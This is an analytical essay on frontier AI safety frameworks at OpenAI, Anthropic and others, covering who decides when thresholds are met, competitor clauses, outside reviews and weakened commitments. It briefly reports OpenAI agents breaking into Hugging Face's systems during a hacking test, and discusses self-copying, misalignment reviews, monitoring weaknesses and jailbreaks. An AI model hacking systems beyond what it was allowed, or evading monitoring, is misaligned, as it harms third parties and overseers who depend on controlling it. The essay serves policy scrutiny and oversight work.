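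A company's reasons for choosing a threshold can also help, if they refer to danger rather than to its own products. In 2023, OpenAI gave a reason for each of its levels. It set the High threshold for biology where it did because enabling people with basic training to create biological weapons would greatly increase access to them. But a company could find a plausible reason for many different thresholds. Aviation regulators can do better because they have enough data on failures to set an acceptable chance of catastrophe per hour of flight. AI developers have no comparable data, so they cannot yet show that a given level of ability corresponds to an acceptable level of risk.

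Changes to a threshold as models approach it are also informative, but can be hard to interpret. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that the early signs of self-copying listed in its first policy would no longer require ASL-3 safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. It may have corrected a threshold that was too low, or removed one that was about to become inconvenient. Its models' scores on the self-copying tests at the time would help to show which. OpenAI's change to its Critical threshold for cybersecurity is simpler to interpret because it made the threshold easier to reach, against the company's commercial interest.

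Harm caused by models below a threshold is evidence that the threshold is too high. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had rated no earlier model Critical, the level at which its framework required safeguards throughout development. The damage was far smaller than the catastrophes the framework addresses, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. Even so, OpenAI now requires its new monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only High.

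## Finding who can decide that a requirement does not apply

A model officially reaches a capability threshold only when somebody decides that it has, and that person usually works for the developer. Frontier safety frameworks contain many discretionary clauses, which let the company decide whether a requirement applies or has been met. A reader can find these clauses by following a model through five decisions and noting who makes each one and by what standard.

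The table shows who can decide that a requirement does not apply under two frameworks. Anthropic's version took effect in July 2026, and OpenAI's dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called its framework the foundation of its approach in May, three months before announcing a rewrite.

| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | Staff: "our team develops or adopts evaluations" | Staff, with "flexibility in how risk thresholds are evaluated" |
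| Declaring a threshold reached | Safety Advisory Group, by "holistic judgment" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, "if we determine" it |
| Judging safeguards sufficient | Chief executive, on the group's advice that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same two, who judge the "adequacy of the risk assessment" |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Chief executive, whose duties include "accepting any residual risks" | The same two, if the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" |
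| Ordering a pause | Chief executive, who makes "go/no-go decisions" | The same two; the company "would strongly consider pausing" |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders. The chief executive appoints them for one-year terms, can reject their recommendations, and can act without consulting them. The board can reverse a decision "where necessary". At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who both carries out and interprets the policy. The officer and the chief executive report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the company's directors. A decision needs approval from both the board and the trust only when the company's argument relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models.

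These decisions affect different parts of the expected cost. Easy tests and generous readings of the results lower the chance that the company declares a crossing. A lax standard for safeguards lowers the cost of compliance, because the company can stop spending sooner. Accepting a risk, or deciding against a pause, has the same effect as waiving the promise. If the company in the worked example became half as likely to declare a crossing and accepted safeguards that cost half as much, its expected cost would fall from $80 million to $20 million without any change to the text of the commitment.

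The standard for safeguards is especially loose in OpenAI's framework. The company can argue that it has dealt with misuse because the model refuses dangerous requests, monitors catch abusers in time, or only trusted people have access. The framework doesn't state how reliable any of these must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the phrase "sufficiently minimize" because it leaves the required level of assurance open and so would fit any level of danger. A filter that stops nine attacks in ten and one that stops 999 in a thousand could both pass if the decision-makers were satisfied.

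Anthropic's plan has a firmer standard for models that could help people with basic training make known biological weapons. The company promises filters at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose, in 2025. An outsider with access to both sets of filters could, in principle, test whether it had kept that promise.

### How twelve frameworks score

SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades developers' risk management, examined how much the frameworks specify in advance. For *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published each score with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

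Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve documents on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score for the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The researchers judged pause policies against a commitment to stop development or deployment whenever the company could not achieve the required level of control. Most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing, and the researchers could not tell who had the final say or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition,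 so an employee who wanted a pause would struggle to prove that the company's own limit required one.

Few companies described anyone whose job was to challenge such decisions. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, and only three other companies scored above zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The study also found that some commitments had weakened between versions and that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors.

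The main limit of the scores is that they are based on documents, and a developer's conduct may be better or worse. A developer can score zero for audit despite running a strict internal one if its framework doesn't mention it, and can score well by promising an audit it never holds. The researchers assessed only whether commitments were present, not their quality, and they acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. Their benchmark comes from a proposal whose lead author also worked on the study, so a low score partly measures distance from SaferAI's own ideal. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% does not apply to the text in the first table.

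The scores are most useful for estimating cost as a rough measure of how much each company left itself free to decide later, though they can't show what it will decide.

### Whether OpenAI's text guarantees anything

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached a more sweeping conclusion about OpenAI's framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used the theory of affordances, which studies what actions an object makes possible for particular people. A football, for instance, makes a game possible for people who know how to play. They treated the framework as such an object and asked what it made possible for the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

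The researchers classified each passage by its strength, according to whether it allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action. Only demands and refusals cannot be bypassed. They classified the board committee's oversight as a request, and the chief executive's power to reject the advisory group's advice as something the text allows. They found no demands, and the one refusal they listed prevents the group from blocking the chief executive.

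They also compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk from the academic literature. OpenAI prioritized testing in only three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. From all this they concluded that the framework does not guarantee any practice that would reduce risk.

In an appendix on security, OpenAI wrote that it "will require the following practices for High capability models", including multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and audits by outside firms. In ordinary English that is a demand, but OpenAI describes the appendix as a whole as illustrative.

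The researchers discount such wording partly because, they say, the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". But a statute is also a document, and it binds people because breaking it has consequences. The researchers' objection applies to every company policy, however strict, so it can't show whether OpenAI's is looser than the rest.

Their other, much better reason is that OpenAI gave its chief executive all the final decisions, so the chief executive could waive the security list too, and only the board could object. This supports a narrower conclusion, that OpenAI named practices it would require but its framework gives nobody outside its leadership and board the power to insist on them.

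Coggins and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm. Their evidence is that OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" ratings, explaining that these had played no part in its practical work. In the paper's terms, that looks more like allowing a release than encouraging one. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one framework and did not systematically analyse the surrounding laws, which could give outsiders powers that the framework does not.

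### The reason not to declare a threshold

Declaring a crossing is the most sensitive of the five decisions because it triggers the costly duties. In the worked example, a company that declares a crossing has a 50% chance of paying $500 million, so its expected cost is $250 million. Staying silent costs nothing unless someone finds out. Even if discovery were certain, a company facing a $100 million penalty would still pay less by staying silent.

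This incentive can matter even when everyone is honest, because results near a threshold are often ambiguous and the people who interpret them know which reading would delay a launch. Anthropic acknowledges a general form of this conflict in its current policy, writing that work on safeguards can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Under the same policy, Anthropic must classify a model as "highly capable" if it concludes that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. That classification can trigger a compulsory outside review and, in some circumstances, a delay to development.

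Anthropic crosses the threshold if it determines either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of models normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic has a lot of room for judgement in deciding how fast capabilities are improving and how much of the improvement comes from automation.

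Developers have nevertheless applied safeguards when they were unsure whether a model had reached a threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. Both companies had prepared for those thresholds, so applying the safeguards was less of a burden than it would have been a year earlier.

Astra is stronger evidence against the worry, because OpenAI had not finished the safeguards for the Critical level when it warned that the model might have reached that level. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. The pause followed the Hugging Face breach, though, so OpenAI had other reasons to act.

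We cannot use these cases to estimate how often developers declare a crossing, because outsiders usually cannot count the times a developer decides not to declare one. But given these cases, a rate near zero is implausible, at least when safeguards are ready or an incident has drawn attention.

Whether a requirement applies also depends on how the developer handles doubt. For Opus 4, doubt was enough to require stronger safeguards. For automated research, Anthropic now treats the threshold as met "if we determine" that a model has crossed it. If Anthropic were unsure whether progress had doubled, the threshold would therefore be unmet. It could still be met if Anthropic were unsure only about the role of automation, since that role need only be plausible.

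### What outside reviewers have found

A disagreement of this kind arose in November 2026 over the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. But where a duty depends on the company's own determination, an outsider's view that a model has plausibly crossed the threshold does not trigger it.

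Readers can do little to settle the disagreement themselves. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

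Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined a different part of Anthropic's reasoning in an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. They assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody had intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

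They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review is encouraging evidence that outside checking can uncover problems. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it and did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check its argument better than the evidence behind it. Their agreement was also based on the models' limited abilities, a reason that will weaken as models improve. And if the reviewers had found the risk too high, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would still have made the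 final decision.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its published criticism is evidence that these ties have not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because even an independent reviewer may have no power to stop a release.

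Anthropic has allowed broader reviews than its written duties require. It must obtain a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is highly capable and contains significant redactions. The trust can request a review in other cases, and it approves the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. In a full review, the reviewers may publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of the company's conduct. That would be stronger than the October arrangement, in which the company held a veto.

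Anthropic also promises to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a report on time, but not that they had judged a threshold correctly. Like outside certification in Responsible Care, the review seems unlikely to change much unless someone acts on a bad result.

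Employees may be a more effective check, since they are harder to keep uninformed. Anthropic promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously. OpenAI lets its employees request a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendations. An engineer who sees that managers have misread a result can complain or resign, which raises the expected penalty for breaking the promise.

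OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing only if the company thinks a release warrants it and testers are available. OpenAI has since gone further in practice. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began a pilot in November 2026 in which METR and three other organisations assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to a similar arrangement in September.

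### The case for discretion

Developers have a good argument for not specifying tests in advance, because fixed tests quickly become outdated. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024. It explained that predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because it found that the shorter interval had forced staff to repeat evaluations when they could have been improving them.

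A fixed test can also let a dangerous model through. OpenAI treats any single test result as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out. Discretion lets a company's experts act when they have good reason to think a test missed something, whereas a company bound only by a fixed score could still release a model that scored just below the threshold.

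Anthropic has acknowledged that its threshold for automated research has proven difficult to put into practice. It revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Each revision also gave the company a chance to delay a costly duty.

This argument supports flexible tests, but it is a much weaker reason to let the company that would pay for the safeguards also have the final say on the results. SaferAI's study found the widest gap between the median framework and the combined best practices in governance, where improvement depends least on new science. A developer can appoint an internal auditor or give its board a veto even while tests for biological weapons risk are imperfect.

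Anthropic accepts part of this criticism and recommends that third parties ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. In the meantime, a company could keep its tests flexible and still make its promise more demanding by committing to apply the safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic's policy required in May 2025.

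## Reading the clauses about competitors

A competitor clause makes a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Some of these clauses let a developer use weaker safeguards when a rival does less, even after declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Others require it to do more when rivals do more or lag far behind. Their effect on cost depends on what triggers them, how much evidence the developer needs, whether it must tell the public, and how low its safeguards may go.

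| Clause | Trigger | Evidence required | Duty to tell the public | Lowest standard allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor threatens imminent catastrophe | Not specified | Make the case publicly where possible | Not stated |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Not specified | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI | Not stated |
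| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Announce the change | More protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Not specified | None stated | Not stated |
| Meta, 2025 | Other tools already make the same catastrophe possible | Meta's own assessment | None stated | Meta's rules for less dangerous models |
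| Anthropic, 2026: in the lead | No competitor will soon have a comparable model | "Clear evidence" | None in the clause | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic, 2026: careful rivals | All competitors with such models can make that argument | "Strong evidence" | None in the clause | At least equal to those competitors |
| Anthropic, 2026: a better safeguard | A competitor has one that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | "Strong evidence" | None in the clause | A significant effort to match it |

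### Permission to do less

Anthropic's first clause, from 2023, was narrow. It allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example, which Williams and Freund quote, was "a clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help with the defence. A commercial rival that skipped some tests would not have qualified. In October 2024 the company extended the clause to any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, so an ordinary competitor could now trigger it. In return, Anthropic promised to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

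Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has its clause about competitors in a footnote, while its opening describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the opening would have overestimated how much the commitment could require Anthropic to give up.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and attached four conditions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed. OpenAI would also have to announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Under the framework itself, OpenAI would share information to support the claim that its safeguards were more protective, and could make the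 adjustment only in the capability area where the rival had moved.

The confirmation requirement makes the clause hard to use, because developers keep many details of their safeguards secret. The minimum standard, which is that OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, is a much weaker constraint. If OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of attacks and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be more protective. If the rival then removed its filters, OpenAI could go lower again.

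OpenAI's framework also allows the same result less conspicuously. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and the public evidence about their safeguards. The four conditions do not apply to this judgement, so the group could accept a weaker filter partly because a rival's model was already available, without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

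In the worked example, suppose a rival has a 0.4 chance of triggering such a clause, and that the remaining safeguards would then cost $100 million instead of $500 million. The average cost of compliance falls to $340 million, and the expected cost of the commitment falls from $80 million to about $54 million.

### Counting only the added risk

These permissions rest on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the risk from rivals' models. Some companies build this comparison into their thresholds or safeguards, so they never have to invoke an exception. In 2025 Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. If a rival released an equally dangerous model first, Meta's model would no longer uniquely enable the catastrophe, and the duty to stop would not apply.

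Google DeepMind's third framework, published in September 2025, is vaguer. The company reasoned that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every developer of dangerous models adopts them, so it presented them as recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but did not specify how many others or how similar the measures would have to be.

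Blocking a would-be poisoner's request achieves little if a rival's model would give the same help, but this reasoning can leave much of the danger attributed to no one. Suppose one unguarded model creates a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, two create a 6% chance because the same attackers would use either, and guarding both removes the risk. If neither company guards its model, each can truthfully argue that guarding its own would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. Those two reductions add up to two of the six points, and neither company counts the other four.

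Marginal-risk reasoning also works better for misuse than for accidents. An attacker needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little risk. But a model that escapes its developer's control is a separate danger, whatever other models have done. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it and how well they can look inside it. A rival's carelessness changes neither of these, yet OpenAI's clause covers all three of its tracked areas, including AI that improves itself.

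Anthropic restricts the argument more than the others do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This makes the argument easier to criticize, though it does not require stronger safeguards.

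### Duties to do more

Appendix A of Anthropic's February 2026 policy, by contrast, lists three situations in which the company's duties grow because of where its competitors stand. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so a competitor that caught up could end the delay before Anthropic had finished its safety argument.

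Anthropic must also delay as needed if every competitor that has highly capable models, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own protection is worse than theirs. This duty doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make such an argument. The wording leaves unclear whether Anthropic would have to match the most careful of these companies or only a typical one.

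Outside those situations, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard that is much better than its own and would cost no more to put in place. It does not promise to delay a model in the meantime. This clause is still the most likely to raise costs soon, because it applies to all models and one competitor's progress is enough to trigger it.

None of the duties to delay applies in a close race against at least one careless developer. Anthropic then relies instead on its own, more modest plans and on its executives' discretion to pause, which it made explicit in April 2026.

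Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not keep up, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors are careful or far behind. The change also reverses the effect of missing information. Anthropic's safeguards now stay at the lower level if it cannot confirm that its competitors are careful, while OpenAI's stay strict if it cannot confirm what a rival has done. Anthropic writes that in many cases it will not have enough information to determine whether a scenario applies.

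A duty that applies only in favourable circumstances can have a low expected cost. If the $500 million duty in the worked example applied only when Anthropic was clearly ahead or all its competitors were careful, and the chance of that was 0.2, the expected cost would fall from $80 million to $16 million.

### A two-company game

Conditional promises can be a loophole or a sensible precaution, depending on how rivals respond. In a hypothetical example, two companies each decide at every model release whether to apply proper safeguards or skip them. The table gives invented profits per release in millions of dollars, with the company's profit first and the rival's second.

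| | Rival guards | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company guards | 300, 300 | 0, 400 |
| Company skips | 400, 0 | 200, 200 |

Both companies do better if both use safeguards than if both skip them, perhaps because accidents would frighten customers away from the whole industry. But each company earns more at that release by skipping them, whatever the other does.

Suppose the company promises to guard its models unconditionally. If the rival cares only about profit and believes the promise, it skips guarding its own models and earns $400 million instead of $300 million. The company then earns nothing, when it could earn $200 million by skipping too. It will keep the promise only if the penalty for breaking it is more than $200 million per release. If the rival were certain to guard, a penalty of just over $100 million, about half as much, would be enough.

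Now suppose that both companies promise to guard until the other skips, and to skip at every release after that. A company that breaks the agreement gains $100 million once and loses $100 million at each later release. If there is always an 80% chance of another release, it can expect four more, so it would lose $400 million to gain $100 million. Even without an outside penalty, keeping the agreement is more profitable for both companies whenever the chance of another release is above 50%. The agreement fails if a company expects the next model to give it such a large lead that later releases hardly matter.

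A conditional promise can also fail if cheating is hard to see. If a company could skip safeguards for four releases before its rival noticed, its expected gain would be about $295 million and its later loss about $205 million, so cheating would be profitable. A conditional promise therefore needs a way to check what rivals do, and a vague trigger is a serious weakness.

The competitor clauses in real frameworks are weaker than the promise in the game. OpenAI wrote that it "could" adjust its safeguards, so a rival cannot be sure that OpenAI would respond. A threat to match a rival's lower standard works only if being matched would leave the rival worse off. If the rival would earn $450 million when both companies skipped, it would skip anyway, and matching it would only add a second careless company.

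A matching rule can lower safeguards or raise them, depending on which company sets the standard. Rate safeguards from 0 to 10, and suppose the company is at 8 and its rival at 5. A rule to match the weakest would let the company drop to 5, and then to 2 if the rival dropped to 2. If both companies had to match the strongest, the rival would have to rise to 8, and neither would put itself at a competitive disadvantage by improving its safeguards first. OpenAI's clause allows something close to matching the weakest, because OpenAI need only stay slightly above its rival. Anthropic's promise to adopt better safeguards is closer to matching the strongest, but it covers only measures that Anthropic could adopt as easily as its competitor could.

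### The collective-action argument

Anthropic argues that it cannot make the industry safe by itself. If it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore treats its most demanding standards as recommendations for the industry and does not promise to meet them alone.

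In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, made a similar case in November 2026. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they proposed that companies agree on limits to AI's capabilities and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. They did not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, which are the details that determine whether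 restraint lasts in the two-company game.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective-action problem is real, but fear that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting its new transparency measures. They also think the older kind of clause is dangerous because it gives a company a reason to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. They add that if regulation is the solution, Anthropic should push harder for it.

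Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, rejects the companies' position more completely. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him as writing of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." It also quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who applied the competitive argument to countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If the argument were taken that far, almost no restraint would be justified, because anyone can always point to a rival who might continue.

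The argument is strongest against long, unconditional pauses, which could lose a careful company its place at the frontier without stopping anyone else. It is weaker against short delays or affordable safeguards. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 without waiting for rivals, though it described the competitive disadvantage as real. The argument also depends on a careful company reducing the total risk by staying at the frontier. That could happen if other developers adopt its safety research, but its presence may also make them race faster.

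Even if Anthropic is right about the danger from careless competitors, it did not have to change its default. It could have kept strict safeguards as the rule and required public proof before making an exception, much as OpenAI did. Williams and Freund give the best reason against that approach. Companies are tempted to understate marginal risk, so it may be more honest for a company to admit in advance what it will not do alone.

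### Whether anyone has invoked a clause

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have formally invoked a clause that permits weaker safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 clause requires it to announce any adjustment, and it has made no known announcement. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". But OpenAI's advisory group can consider rivals' models without invoking the clause, and a rival's release can automatically change the result of Meta's test. Competitors' conduct may therefore have lowered a safeguard without any announcement.

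A company invokes a clause about competitors when it applies an existing rule to something a rival has done and accepts any conditions attached. Anthropic instead rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping its pause commitment because of what competitors might do. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, stressed in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

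Rewriting a policy can be easier than invoking its clause about competitors. Anthropic's board can change its policy without evidence about any particular competitor. It only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about the change, but it would need the Trust's approval for a decision that relied heavily on marginal risk. Constantin attributes OpenAI's August 2026 rewrite to Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face breach, not to rivals' weaker safeguards.

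It is less clear whether any of Anthropic's duties to do more have taken effect. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, stated on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, but did not identify which part. Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Appendix A could require such a delay from a company with a clear lead. But according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic said it paused because safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development, and the policy lets it pause for that reason whatever its competitors are doing.

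## Comparing versions to find weakened promises

A developer can also make a promise cheaper by rewriting it before it falls due. The worked example gave the promise a 0.5 chance of surviving both waivers and rewrites. A developer's past revisions are the best public evidence for a more realistic figure, and a reader can examine them in five steps:

1. Collect every dated version, along with any changelogs and announcements.
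2. Match each promise in the old text with its counterpart in the new one.
3. Classify the change as stronger, weaker, clearer or removed.
4. Check whether the company announced the change and gave a reason.
5. Note how close the company's best model was to the relevant threshold.

Starting from the old text helps because someone who reads only the new one won't notice what is missing. A reader can then classify a change by comparing what each version would require the company to do about the same hypothetical model. If the old version required safeguards and the new one doesn't, the promise is weaker, even if the company calls the change a clarification.

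A change is announced if the company publicly identifies it, and quiet if outsiders can find it only by comparing the texts. A company can publicize a new version and still make quiet changes in it.

Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and prints a changelog at the end of the current one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on recent changes to the policy. By May 2026 Anthropic had posted redlines, which are copies with every change marked, for four of its seven revisions, but not for those of October 2024, March 2025 and February 2026. The February 2026 revision was a complete rewrite, so a redline might have been unreadable, but Anthropic described the March 2025 revision as minor updates.

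### Anthropic's changes from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the main changes between versions 1.0 and 3.4 that weakened or removed a promise or narrowed a threshold. Where Anthropic later treated the threshold as reached, the last column shows how long after the change it did so.

| Date | Change | Classification | Announced and explained? | Nearest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Early self-copying calls for more testing, not ASL-3 safeguards | Weaker | Yes | ASL-3, seven months away |
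| March 2025 | No promise to define the next safety level in advance | Removed | In the changelog, but not in the web notes | ASL-3, 52 days away |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Weaker | Yes, as a "minor revision" | ASL-3, eight days away |
| February 2026 | No commitment to pause | Removed | Yes, at length | Entry-level AI research, hard to rule out |
| February 2026 | No separate threshold for entry-level AI research | Removed | Not in the official announcement | The same |
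| April 2026 | Automated research means doubled progress, not doubled productivity | Clearer, without the easier reading | Yes | Automated research, seven months away |
| July 2026 | AI help that only offsets a slowdown does not count | Clearer, without the easier reading | Yes | Automated research, four months away |
| July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular staff | Weaker | Yes | None |

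### Changes before the first threshold

In October 2024 Anthropic turned its ASL-3 threshold for early self-copying into a "checkpoint", which required only further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold while it was still learning about the danger, and that it no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3. Even if those reasons were good, the change weakened the promise, because a model that passed half the self-copying tasks would have required ASL-3 safeguards in September 2024 but not in November.

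Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. Its most recent tests were three days late. Some tests omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. The company had also replaced the self-copying tasks with others, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most.

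The new version resolved two of these problems by doubling the testing interval to six months and removing the ambiguity about the tasks. Such rule changes are worth looking out for, because a company that amends a rule after breaking it will appear compliant to anyone who checks only the current text. Here the breaches were small and the company disclosed them itself.

The same revision no longer required experts to attack an ASL-3 model before Anthropic's own staff or trusted customers used it, as long as the company had access controls and monitoring. Anthropic also stopped promising to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

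In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise could have stopped a training run until the definition existed, whereas the new one required only a review. Anthropic said plainly in the changelog that it had decided not to keep the commitment. In its web notes on the same version, it mentioned the new review and thresholds but not the promise they replaced.

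The May 2025 change concerned insiders, people who misuse the access their job gives them. ASL-3 security previously had to protect against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very capable employee recruited by a foreign government. On 14 May Anthropic widened the exception to cover all sophisticated insiders and all those working for a state. Eight days later it announced that it had activated the ASL-3 safeguards.

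Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much. This argument about likelihood is reasonable, but a single thief who published the weights could give everyone an unguarded model.

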